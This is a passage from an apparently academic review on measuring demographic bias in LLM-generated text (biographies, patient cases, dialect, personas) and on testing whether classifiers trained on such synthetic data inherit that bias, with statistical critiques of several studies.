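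A sentiment score would not reveal the problem. Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text. VADER, a common program for measuring it, combines ratings of individual words into a score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Mensah's biography would probably score higher than Reed's because of words like "warmth" and "proud". Regard, a measure that Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the attitude a text expresses towards a person. "She removed a malignant tumour and stopped a fatal bleed" has negative words but shows high regard for the surgeon, whereas "He was delighted to be allowed to carry the surgeon's bag" is cheerful but gives the man a low standing. Measuring regard would not reveal the problem with Mensah's biography either, because both surgeons come across well. A more useful check would be to count how many biographies in each group mention training, an employer, a type of operation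 and a senior post.

Equal sentiment across groups is weak evidence of equal treatment. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that Hanna and colleagues found no significant differences between racial groups in how positive or subjective GPT's health-related texts were. The texts could still have differed in what they praised people for. Praise can also imply low expectations. The title of Sojib and colleagues' study of stories about older adults includes the sentence "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change", which compliments Margaret by treating eagerness as unusual in older people.

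### Facts and labels

Someone who knows the subject can compare accuracy by checking a random sample from each group. If the label is right for 95% of 200 men's biographies and 85% of 200 women's, the overall figure of 90% does not show the gap. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 16 percentage points, so a much smaller sample might not detect it.

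Facts about a culture need checkers who know it. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, recruited 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages in India. Each read five stories set in their own area, in English or in their own language, and marked the faults. Six models had written the 540 stories. The readers sorted the faults into seven categories that the researchers had developed with an earlier group of participants:

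- cultural inaccuracies, such as jewellery meant for the bride and groom on a wedding guest
- unlikely scenarios, such as a whole city decorated for one wedding
- clichés, such as a school uniform of festival clothes
- oversimplifications, such as "Kolkata fish curry" in place of the name of a dish
- factual errors, such as a desert at the edge of Jodhpur
- linguistic errors, such as a word for an uncle applied to an aunt
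- logical errors, such as a temple priest called Father Thomas

The readers found at least one fault in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.42 per story. The study included no stories about other countries, so these figures can't show whether the models write worse stories about India than about, say, England. It also included no stories by human authors, and readers whose task is to look for faults would probably find some in those too. The comparisons within India are more informative. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more fault than stories set in cities of over a million. Stories in languages with little text online, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many faults as stories in English, and many of the extra faults were language errors.

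Counting faults per story also favors vague stories. Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults, at 3.5 per story, but its stories averaged only 45.7 culturally specific items, such as dishes, garments and rituals. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 faults per story but averaged 87.1 such items, and it misrepresented 4.5% of them, compared with 8.6% for Llama. Stories with fewer specific details have fewer chances to get one wrong, so an auditor should divide the number of errors by the number of such details.

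Developers also use models to label examples, and the label can change with the person's group. For *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) made a male and a female version of each of 50 real hospital notes about heart and circulatory disease, then asked GPT-4o 100 times per version for a ranked list of diagnoses. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly between the versions in 11 notes, and was worse for women in eight of them. The three in which it was better for women involved blood clots in the lungs or legs. The largest gap was for a swollen abdominal artery, which had an average rank of 6.23 for men and 9.11 for women.

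*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with 19 teaching cases and several racial groups. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly affected the rank of the correct diagnosis in seven cases, but no group did worse across all of them. For a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, GPT-4 correctly put glandular fever first for every White patient, but for only 64% of Hispanic men and 64% of Asian men. It put gonorrhoea first for the rest of these men. Averaging over all the diagnoses could hide an error like this, so label accuracy should be reported for each combination of group and label.

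Omissions are harder to see than errors, and they can affect the majority group. *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases* examined 14 leaflets about heart health that GPT-4 had revised, half for women and half for men. Most of the revisions added information relevant to the reader's sex, but three of the women's leaflets described women as more emotionally reactive. Four of the men's leaflets left out erectile dysfunction, a warning sign of heart disease, although the prompt had asked for it.

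### Variety within a group

Flattening means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. The usual measure is an average distance between texts, like the one that Gadhia and colleagues calculated for Olmo 3's narratives. If vᵢ is the embedding of text i (the list of numbers that represents its meaning), the average pairwise distance among n texts is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)),

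where the sum covers every pair of texts, and the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. D is 0 if all the texts are identical, and it grows as they differ more.

Detecting flattening requires comparing D for the generated texts with D for human-written texts about the same group, because a low D may only reflect that real people in that group have more in common than people in another. Suppose that human-written biographies have a D of 0.50 for male surgeons and 0.40 for female surgeons, and that generated biographies have a D of 0.30 for the men and 0.24 for the women. The generator has kept 60% of the variety in each case, so it has flattened both groups equally, although its biographies of women are more alike than its biographies of men.

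Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, made such comparisons for 16 American identities, including Black women, non-binary people, people with impaired vision and Baby Boomers (then aged 59 to 77). They had 3,200 people answer open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. They told four models to answer as a member of each group and collected 100 answers per group and question. Besides pairwise distance, they measured the total variance of the embeddings, the proportion of unusual phrases, and how many of five categories the answers covered.

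All four models' answers were less varied than people's, by nearly every measure and for nearly every group. For example, the models often wrote that others ignore non-binary people's pronouns, as if all non-binary people had the same experience, but one real participant used both "he" and "they". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to cover only three of the five categories in 100 answers, though this measure is less reliable because people categorised their own answers and GPT-3.5 categorised the models'.

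The models also flattened White people and men, so a shortage of text about a group can't be the main cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the training objective, which they think rewards a model for producing the likeliest answer. But a model that minimises this objective keeps the proportions in its corpus, and the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, so the objective alone doesn't explain the loss of variety. All four models had also had some form of fine-tuning, which could have narrowed their answers. In Olmo 3, post-training created a gap in variety between narratives about women and those about men.

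Pairwise distance can't distinguish varied text from nonsense. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its answers became incoherent and its share of unusual phrases rose above people's, although the other three measures stayed below the human level. The average distance can also hide repetition. If a set contains 50 copies of one biography and 50 copies of another, and the two are 0.8 apart, its average distance is about 0.40, the same as for 100 different biographies in which every pair is 0.4 apart.

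The Vendi score, which Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in their study, separates these two sets. It estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. To calculate it, one takes the table of similarities between all the texts, divides it by n, finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, and computes

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is about 2 for the repeated biographies and about 12 for the different ones. Neither measure shows whether the variety is useful. For example, biographies of women surgeons could describe different hair and clothes but all give the same career path.

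### Whether members of the group recognise themselves

Text can be varied and still read like an outsider's idea of a group. Wang and colleagues tested for this by collecting answers from members of each group and from outsiders asked to answer as members. They then measured which set of answers each model's were closer to. They used six measures and four models, which gave 24 comparisons per group on the question of what life is like for its members.

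The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 16 of the 24 comparisons for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision, and 23 for White people. On political questions, the counts were 32, 27 and 15 out of 48. The models also did badly on politics when portraying women and people aged 18 to 26, but the researchers don't single out Baby Boomers. All six measures use the same answers, so 16 results out of 24 are weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be. In a typical failure, GPT-4 was told to discuss immigration as someone with impaired vision and wrote about not fully seeing the crowds at the border.

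The poor result for White people counts against the idea that imbalance harms only minorities. White Americans write much of the text in English corpora, but Wang and colleagues suggest that they rarely mention being White, so text with the words "White person" may come disproportionately from others. The same may be true of text that names non-binary people or people with impaired vision, because other people often discuss them. If this explanation is right, the quality of the output depends more on who wrote the passages that name a group than on how much text there is about the group.

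The most direct test of authenticity is to show members of a group real and generated text without saying which is which. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye et al., 2025) did this for African American Language with 228 Black Americans. Participants saw the beginning of a real interview or tweet, followed by either the real continuation or one by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. The models' prompts included two to five real examples of the language. Participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 to +2.

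For the interviews, the real continuations had an average rating of 0.18 for containing features of the language, and the models' averaged between 0.72 and 1.18. For sounding like something a Black American would say, the real ones scored 0.39 and the models' between 0.85 and 1.01. Not all the differences were statistically significant, but none favoured the human text. The researchers had expected the models to do badly because the language is rare in training corpora.

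Generated text may get high ratings partly because it exaggerates the language's features. Participants tended to disagree that the real tweets contained these features, rating them at −0.57. A generator that put a conspicuous feature in every sentence would score higher on this scale than many real speakers. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers could find the models' usage excessive. Participants also rated Llama's tweets as slightly mocking, at 0.14, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets.

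Good averages can also hide offensive examples. One interviewer asked whether the speaker liked a child's current school, and Llama continued the interview with talk of tough neighbourhoods, coming from nothing, and resilience. One participant gave this continuation the strongest possible rating for mockery.

### Counting the grammar of generated dialect

Dunlap and McCoy (2026) counted grammatical features instead of asking for ratings in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o mini and smaller Llama and Gemma models each write 1,000 life stories in the form of interviews with African Americans, and compared these stories with 272 real interviews from the same collection that Sandoval and colleagues used. The table gives the number of sentences per 10,000 in which their software detected each feature.

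| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| Several negatives, as in "I don't never have no problems" | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| "Be" for habits, as in "He be doing too much" | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |

Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", probably the best known of these features, and underused the other two. GPT-4o mini hardly used "ain't". A model trained on such interviews would learn the wrong frequencies for common features of the language.

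The exact figures depend on the software, whose reliability is hard to judge. Dunlap and McCoy report that it was 99% accurate in detecting the habitual "be" in a small sample of about 500 sentences. But only about 0.3% of the sentences in the real interviews contain this feature, so a program that never detected it would be 99.7% accurate on them. Reporting how many of the real cases the software found, and how many of its detections were correct, would have been more useful. The gaps for "ain't" are more reliable, because a program can find the word by simple matching.

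These results seem to contradict Sandoval and colleagues', although both studies used GPT-4o mini. One likely reason is that Sandoval and colleagues' prompts supplied real examples and asked for a short continuation, while Dunlap and McCoy's named the language or the speaker's background and asked for thousands of words without an example. The measures also differ, and a reader may find a passage authentic because of its vocabulary and spelling without noticing that a grammatical feature is half as common as it should be. Developers need the ratings if they want text that people will accept, and also the counts if they want to train a model to parse real speech.

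Dunlap and McCoy then read ten interviews generated by each model and found many of the same stories: an absent father, a neighbourhood full of drug dealers, and an escape through basketball or the army. Many phrases also recurred across interviews. Yet the models' sentences were more positive on average than the real speakers' (0.146 to 0.260 on VADER's scale, compared with 0.135). GPT-4o mini had the highest score, with almost 20 percentage points more positive sentences than the real interviews. The generated interviews therefore appeared more positive and more stereotyped than the real ones, though the researchers measured only the sentiment and did not count how often the themes occurred.

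### Words that mark a group

A word list of known stereotypes can miss the ones a model uses. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduces a method that needs no list. Linguists call a group "marked" when people usually mention its identity, and "unmarked" when people treat it as the default. In American English, writers are more likely to mention a surgeon's race and gender if she is a Black woman than if he is a White man. The method compares texts about marked and unmarked groups and finds the words that distinguish them.

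Suppose a word occurs a times among A words about the marked group, and b times among B words about the unmarked group. In simplified form, the method calculates

d = log(a / (A − a)) − log(b / (B − b)), and z = d / √(1/a + 1/b).

If "resilient" appears 40 times in 20,000 words about women surgeons and 8 times in 20,000 words about men, the difference in log-odds (d) is 1.61 and its z-score (z) is 4.2. A word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96. The full version also adjusts each count towards the word's frequency in all the texts, which keeps rare words from seeming distinctive by chance. For a group such as Black women, a word has to distinguish the texts from both those about White people and those about men.

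Cheng and colleagues applied this to 2,700 descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 of people from five ethnic groups and three genders. The distinctive words for White people were mostly physical, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". Those for Black people included "strength" and "resilience", and "resilience" was also distinctive of Black women. "Petite" and "delicate" were distinctive of Asian women, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" of Latina women, and "headscarf" and "religious" of people from the Middle East. The words for non-binary people were mostly about gender, such as "identity", "norms" and "pronouns". None of the top words had a negative sentiment score, and whole descriptions scored 0.83 on average for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5.

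The researchers also compared the generated descriptions of Black and White people with descriptions that people wrote from the same kind of prompt. Words from an existing list of stereotypes appeared at a higher rate in the generated descriptions than in the human-written ones. But the models used only the favourable words, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. GPT-3.5 used words from the list of Black stereotypes more often for White people than for Black people. Someone auditing the model with the list alone might have concluded that GPT-3.5 didn't stereotype Black people, and missed the emphasis on resilience.

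The method requires someone to choose the unmarked group in advance, and it can't detect a fault that both sets of texts share. At a z threshold of 1.96, about 25 of every 1,000 words would seem distinctive of a group by chance. If all 40 uses of "resilient" came from one repetitive biography, z would be just as high, so an auditor should also count how many texts contain the word. A distinctive word also isn't necessarily a stereotype. In texts about Muslim women, some mentions of headscarves are accurate, and only a comparison with real descriptions can show whether there are too many.

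The models in that study are now old, but *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found the same pattern in newer ones. They emphasized resilience when describing themselves as Black people, heritage when describing themselves as members of groups that aren't White, and gender when describing themselves as non-binary people. They also sometimes switched to another language, but only when speaking as Hispanic people.

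People's stereotypes of non-binary people can be much harsher than the vocabulary of the generated descriptions. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) collected keywords for several groups from people and from models. For non-binary people, the most frequent keywords from people were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak". But listing keywords is a different task from writing a description, which may explain part of the contrast.

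### Starting from the disease or the personality

A prompt can also test for stereotypes in the opposite direction, by naming a trait and leaving the model to choose the group. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 for short accounts of patients with 18 diseases, using each of ten prompts 100 times per disease. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people and in women, 97% of the patients were Black and 81% were Black women. About 97% of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis were women, as were 96% of those with multiple sclerosis. Both diseases are more common in women, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. It generally produced too few Asian and Hispanic patients, but too many for hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

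Even if each patient were realistic, the set as a whole would mislead a classifier. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell sarcoidosis from another lung disease, using 1,000 generated patients for each, and 97% of the sarcoidosis patients and 15% of the others are Black. A classifier that used only race would be right for 91% of these patients. It could then miss sarcoidosis in White patients and diagnose it too often in Black patients.

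Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They generated 36,000 accounts and compared the patients' demographics with published US figures. The table shows the number of diseases, out of 18, for which at least one group's share differed from the published figure by more than 20 percentage points. It also shows the median excess of Black patients.

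| Model | Race off by over 20 points | Gender off by over 20 points | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 diseases | 12 diseases | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 diseases | 10 diseases | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 diseases | 12 diseases | 31 points |

The newer models were no better than GPT-4 overall, and their excess of Black patients was much larger. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, which used different prompts, but the new prompts specified a US population, which should have brought the results closer to the US figures. In a sample of 20 accounts, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described diseases as more prevalent in certain groups but gave no numbers. Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be generating typical patients instead of representative ones.

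Models have improved more at writing cases of heart disease. Krieger and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 patient cases covering 15 conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o did so in 11, by an average of 19 points, and overrepresented women in the other four. Still, 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real heart attack patients.

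Amidei and colleagues ran a similar test on personality. They changed the questionnaire answers they gave the models so that every imagined person had the highest possible score for "psychoticism". The share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's descriptions rose from 29% to 89%, while in GPT-3.5's it stayed below 1%. The researchers worry that this treats a minority identity as a disorder. They may be right, but despite the name, the questions on the psychoticism scale are largely about unconventional attitudes, including towards society's rules and marriage. The share of progressives also rose, from 35% to 98%. GPT-4o may therefore have associated non-binary people with rejecting convention more than with mental illness. That is still a stereotype, and a classifier trained on the descriptions could learn it.

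### Whether scarce text explains poor text

Li and colleagues claim that models write worse text about minority groups because their training data contains too little about those groups. If so, quality should fall as the amount of training text falls. The Indian stories fit this prediction, since those about small towns had more factual and cultural errors than those about big cities. The stories in less common languages also fit, but a model that struggles with Odia grammar may still know a lot about Odia speakers.

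Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the knowledge they needed for the stories. They turned the faults that readers had marked into 1,683 questions, which people then checked. For example, after a story put a statue in the wrong place, the question was where in Manipur the statue stands. The models answered 76.9% of the English questions correctly and 59.8% of those in Indian languages. On English questions drawn from a model's own mistakes, they averaged about the same, 76%. So the models could often answer correctly about a fact they had got wrong in a story.

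These scores somewhat overstate the models' knowledge. About 43% of the English questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, so guessing would have helped, and some questions tested whether the model could spot a cliché rather than whether it knew a fact. Scarcity in the pre-training data could also still explain the errors, because a model may have read a fact often enough to recall it when asked, but too rarely to prefer it to a familiar detail when writing a story. OLMo 7B similarly described people from many cultures as wearing T-shirts. The result does rule out the simplest version of the claim, that the model gets facts wrong only because it never learned them.

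Slanted text explains some of the other faults better than scarcity does. The medical stereotypes usually exaggerate a real difference, and a textbook that states the difference without a number would teach a model the association but not its size. Scarcity can't easily explain why the models described White people the way outsiders do, or why Black patients were too common in the medical cases. In Zack and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was also more likely to agree that White men were exaggerating their pain (3.84 on a five-point scale) than that Black women were (2.24), which is the opposite of the human prejudice that researchers usually worry about.

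Post-training is the most plausible source of the constant praise in generated text about minority groups. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may have replaced insults with compliments, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough about its methods for them to check. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that descriptions of people became more positive as models added more of the details themselves, and that words such as "proud", "family", "community" and "heritage" were frequent. This suggests that models have a generally positive style, which becomes a stereotype when a prompt names a minority because the model then describes the person as proud of that identity. A researcher could test whether post-training causes the praise by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same openings to complete and comparing the distinctive words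 in their output.

The prompt's wording also matters, and developers can test different wordings without retraining the model. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers were often closer to those of real Black participants, though not in every model. Names made less difference for White people. Using a name instead of a group label may lead a model to write about a person who has the identity rather than about the identity itself. Amidei and colleagues report that, in research on persona prompts, small changes in how a prompt assigns an identity can also substantially change the amount of stereotyping.

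A developer who finds faults in a set of generated biographies can question the model to look for the cause. If the model can't answer direct questions about women surgeons' careers, it may have read too little about them. If it answers well but still writes biographies about warmth and resilience, the developer can add the facts to the prompt, use names instead of labels, or include a few real biographies as examples. If one of these changes removes the fault, the cause wasn't simply a lack of knowledge, although scarce or slanted training text may have led the model to write this way by default.

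## Testing what a model trained on generated data inherits

A stereotype in generated biographies can harm a job applicant only if a model trained on them learns it, which may not happen. To find out, researchers have to train the model and test it on real people from each group.

### The basic experiment

The researcher trains several copies of one model, keeping every setting the same except the training data. One copy trains on human-written text alone, and the others train on mixtures with progressively larger shares of generated text. Each copy then classifies the same test biographies.

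All the test biographies should be human-written. If a generator makes nearly all its nurses women, and the test biographies come from the same generator, a model that identifies nurses by the word "she" will do well on the test even though it does badly on biographies of real male nurses.

The test set should also contain as many women as men. A random sample of 300 surgeons from De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data would include only about 44 women. Ma and colleagues always evaluate fairness on the true population, whatever data the classifier learned from. A balanced test set is consistent with this, because the fraction of women surgeons that a classifier recognises depends on their biographies, and testing more of them only makes the estimate more precise.

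Finally, the researcher should report the results for every group. *Cyborg Data* (2025) compares the essay scores in the original set with those in training sets that mix original and generated data. Every demographic group had lower average scores in the mixed sets, and the drop was largest when 80% or 90% of the data was generated. Someone who looked at only one minority's scores could have mistaken this general drop for a bias against that minority.

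### The equal opportunity gap

Suppose the test set has 150 men and 150 women who are surgeons, and the classifier recognises 120 of the men and 135 of the women. The equal opportunity gap is

120/150 − 135/150 = 80% − 90% = −10 percentage points.

The negative sign means that the classifier recognises women more often. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one test sample to another, is

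√(0.8 × 0.2/150 + 0.9 × 0.1/150) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −18 to −2. Ma and colleagues drop the sign and report only the size of the gap. In this experiment the sign is worth keeping, because a change from −10 to +10 would otherwise look like no change at all.

To measure the effect of generated data, the researcher compares the gap before and after adding it. Using the same test biographies both times makes this comparison more precise. If the classifier now gets six of the 150 women wrong that it previously got right, and two right that it previously got wrong, the recognition rate for women has fallen by 2.7 points. The standard error is 1.9 points, so even with the same biographies, the drop could be due to chance. Results also vary between training runs, as Nadkarni and colleagues found, and measuring that variation requires repeated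 runs.

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged across professions, as opposite changes can in Thaler and colleagues' amplification score. Squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root avoids this, but random error then looks like bias. If every true gap were zero and each estimate had a standard error of 4 points, the result would still be about 4 points.

The gap also doesn't count people whom the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons. A classifier that labels everyone a surgeon recognises all the real ones and has a gap of zero, so the researcher needs to report its overall accuracy too. A gap can also come from the test set, where the women may have written clearer biographies than the men. Testing each biography again with the names and pronouns switched would separate the effect of gender from that of the writing.

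### Six kinds of prompt

Li and colleagues ran the most extensive experiment of this kind. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, both generated the augmentation data and was trained on it. The real data were 3,600 biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection, 600 each for architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, with equal numbers of women and men. The share of generated data, γ, was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

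The neutral prompt names only the profession, and six other kinds of prompt mention or imply a group. "Contextual" prompts describe one person, while "contrastive" prompts describe two colleagues and ask for a biography of the outstanding one. An "explicit" prompt states one of the person's traits or an "intersectional" combination of them, and an "implicit" prompt gives only a name.

| Type | Example |
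|---|---|
| Contextual single explicit | A female professor |
| Contextual intersectional explicit | A 50-year-old male professor of Portuguese culture |
| Contextual implicit | A person named João |
| Contrastive single explicit | A man and a woman who are nurses in one hospital |
| Contrastive intersectional explicit | A 30-year-old Chinese woman and a 60-year-old Spanish man who are architects in one firm |
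| Contrastive implicit | Fatima and Carlos, who are dentists in one clinic |

Li and colleagues didn't check how many of the generated biographies contain a stereotype, so a biography of a female professor raises their "bias ratio" by the same amount whether or not it is demeaning.

### Biographies, salaries and hiring

After training, the model classified 1,800 real biographies, 150 of men and 150 of women in each profession. Li and colleagues report that accuracy rose for men, whom they call the majority group, and fell for women, for every kind of prompt and every share of generated data. The contrastive explicit and contextual implicit prompts had the most severe effects.

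Measured by the equal opportunity gap, training on the generated biographies made this classifier fairer on average, although the graph's caption describes a wider gap. On the graph, women's accuracy lies between roughly 84.5% and 87%, and men's between roughly 80% and 82%. The classifier recognised women more often from the start, and the gap narrowed partly because it came to recognise fewer of them. The gap could still be larger in some professions, which the averages would not show.

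The changes are also small. A fall of 2.5 percentage points, the full height of the women's part of the graph, amounts to about 22 of 900 women, and a rise of 2 points amounts to 18 of 900 men.

The gap in recommended salaries did widen. Li and colleagues gave the model real biographies of 30 men and 30 women per profession and asked it to recommend an annual salary for each person. The averages ranged from about $115,000 to $135,000 for men and from about $100,000 to $115,000 for women. Both rose when the training data included generated biographies, but men's rose more for every kind of prompt except the contrastive implicit one. Because the men and women in this test are different people, differences in their experience could explain some of the original gap, but not why it grew.

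In the hiring test, the model had to choose one of eight equally qualified candidates from their names alone. Each list contained one man's and one woman's name from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish). The researchers repeated the test 60 times for each profession. A model with no preference would choose each kind of candidate 12.5% of the time. Training on generated biographies made the model choose Spanish candidates more often, especially men, and Arabic candidates less often. When half of the training data was generated, it also chose Chinese women more often. The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities.

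Two details weaken the hiring results. Six of the ten Spanish men's names are also on the Portuguese list, apart from accents, so the model's input often did not indicate which culture a man such as Pedro was supposed to represent. The results also differ between versions of Li and colleagues' paper. In the 2026 version, Spanish men gained most over Spanish women when the share of generated data was 5% or 10%. In the earlier version, *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation* (2025), they gained most at 20% and 50%.

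### Survey answers, offensive language and stories

For culture, Li and colleagues used the international survey questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. One question is whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life. The real training examples contain the average answer of people from a culture, and the generated ones contain Llama's answer when it plays a person from that culture. In the contrastive version, the question is which of two people from different cultures would agree more, which the survey respondents never answered. Each training set had 2,833 examples.

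They then tested the models on 16 datasets for detecting content such as spam, insults or hate speech. The score was macro-F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and gives each category equal weight. They divided the tasks into those directly related to bias, such as detecting homophobia, and those indirectly related, such as detecting vulgar language.

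On the indirectly related tasks, scores generally improved for all four cultures when 10% or 20% of the training data was generated, and for Spanish even at 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra data helped the model generalise. On the directly related tasks, scores fell even when only a small share of the data was generated, and kept falling as that share grew. Most changes were no more than a few points.

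This contrast depends on how they sorted the tasks. They call two Spanish datasets indirectly related to bias, but one contains tweets collected to study misogyny and the other concerns hate speech against immigrants and women. The gains for Spanish therefore came on tasks closely related to bias. For Chinese, the comparison rests on one dataset of each kind, a set of spam messages and a set of dialogues labelled for social bias. These tasks differ in so many ways that their relation to bias may not explain the contrast.

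Li and colleagues also asked the models for stories about characters with names from each culture, and counted the negative adjectives. The proportion of negative adjectives fell for Spanish characters at every share of generated data, but rose noticeably for Arabic characters at 20% and 50%. That rise is the clearest sign of harm to a particular group in the cultural experiments, though it reflects only the tone of the stories.

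### Five rounds with one model

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama for five rounds, each time mixing 3,600 real biographies with 50% generated ones from the neutral prompt. Classification accuracy fell for both men and women. The average recommended salary rose for men and fell for women, by at most about $4,000 each. The model chose Arabic candidates less and less often and Spanish candidates more often, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0506).

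They conclude that bias against the minority accumulates and eventually spreads to the majority. A simpler explanation for the falling accuracy is that repeated training on generated text makes the classifier worse for everyone. Training for five rounds on real biographies alone would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. They also don't make clear whether each round started from the previous round's model or from the original one, and the two procedures can have quite different effects.

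### More women in the data, lower accuracy for women

A scarcity of women in the generated data does not seem to explain the fall in women's accuracy. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote about women more often than men in five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer. The exception was architect.

Li and colleagues found that the change in accuracy favoured men on average, which is odd given the prevalence effect that Ma and colleagues describe. Suppose that half of the training data is generated, and that women make up 25% of the generated architects and 80% of the generated people in each of the other five professions. The real half is balanced, so women make up 37.5% of all the architects and 65% of the people in each other profession. The prevalence effect should then reduce accuracy for women who are architects and for men in the other five professions, so the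 average change should favour women.

The women's biographies may have been numerous but of poor quality. If they resembled the invented biography of Grace Mensah, the classifier would learn little from them. Examining the results for each profession and checking what the biographies contain would test this. But accuracy moved the same way for all the other prompts, including those that fixed the person's gender, so the cause may be something that all the generated data had in common.

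### Different models, opposite directions

Li and colleagues repeated the salary and hiring tests with six more models, each trained on data that was half generated. The largest test used GPT-4o-mini and 89,600 biographies. The table shows how this training changed each model's recommendations.

| Model | Salaries | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rose for both, more for men | Depended on culture as well as gender |
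| GPT-4o-mini | Fell for men, rose for women | More women |
| Qwen3, four sizes | Rose more for men | Fewer women |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Rose more for women | More women |

Training moved both GPT-4o-mini's salary recommendations and its job selections in women's favour, but only the salaries became more equal. The model had recommended higher salaries for men, so raising women's pay and lowering men's reduced the difference. It had already chosen women for about three quarters of the jobs or more, and after training it chose them even more often, which widened the gap.

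Li and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o-mini results to post-training, which may have taught the model to favour historically underrepresented groups. Training on its own biographies could then have strengthened this tendency. The DeepSeek model gives some support to this idea. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model on answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1, so it is related to the Qwen3 models, yet they moved in the opposite direction. The comparison is imperfect because the underlying Qwen model is from an earlier generation, but it is a reason to look beyond the pre-training corpus.

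Among the Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, the salary gap generally grew with size. Li and colleagues conclude from all these tests that bias inheritance occurs across model families and that only its form varies. This claim is hard to refute, because almost any change after training will confirm it if shifts towards men and towards women both count as inheritance. A stricter test would first measure the generator's own preference, then use it to predict which way the trained model will shift.

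### Three proposed explanations

Li and colleagues propose that generated data does harm because it is misaligned in three respects: the values in its answers, the balance of groups, and how its text differs from real text. They designed a correction for each.

**Values.** When Llama answered the survey questions as a person from a given culture, it matched the human answers only about 35% to 60% of the time. It did worse for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. Training on so many wrong answers could plausibly hurt performance. Scores on the directly related tasks fell for all four cultures, so evidence for this explanation would have to show that they fell more where the answers were worse. Four cultures are too few to establish that.

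The neutral biographies contained a surplus of women, so the generated data was unbalanced, but in the wrong direction to explain why accuracy fell for women. Li and colleagues say the surplus probably stems from imbalanced pre-training data. They also attribute the lower accuracy for women to pre-training data, in which they believe men predominate. The same unmeasured imbalance can't explain both results without some further mechanism, such as post-training that reverses the default output but leaves the classifier's weaknesses in place.

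To compare the distributions of generated and real texts, the researchers reduced the model's embeddings of them to three dimensions and plotted them. Generated and real examples usually formed separate clusters, except when cultural prompts kept the original survey question and changed only the answer. The separation therefore partly reflects the prompt design, since a contrastive prompt creates a new question, which will have a different embedding regardless of the model's biases. More importantly, harmless generated text can also differ from real text. If this difference lowers accuracy, the cause is training on generated text in general, and social bias may have little to do with it.

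### What else changed in the training data

The amount of real text probably changed as well. Li and colleagues write about "adding" generated data, but they give the total size of the training set as 3,600 examples, which implies that generated biographies replaced real ones. A generated share of 50% would then leave only 1,800 real biographies. To keep all 3,600 real ones, they would have had to add γ/(1 − γ) × 3,600 generated ones, which is 400 for a share of 10% and 3,600 for a share of 50%. For GPT-4o-mini, they state explicitly that they replaced half of the data. Losing real examples could lower accuracy even if the generated ones were unbiased.

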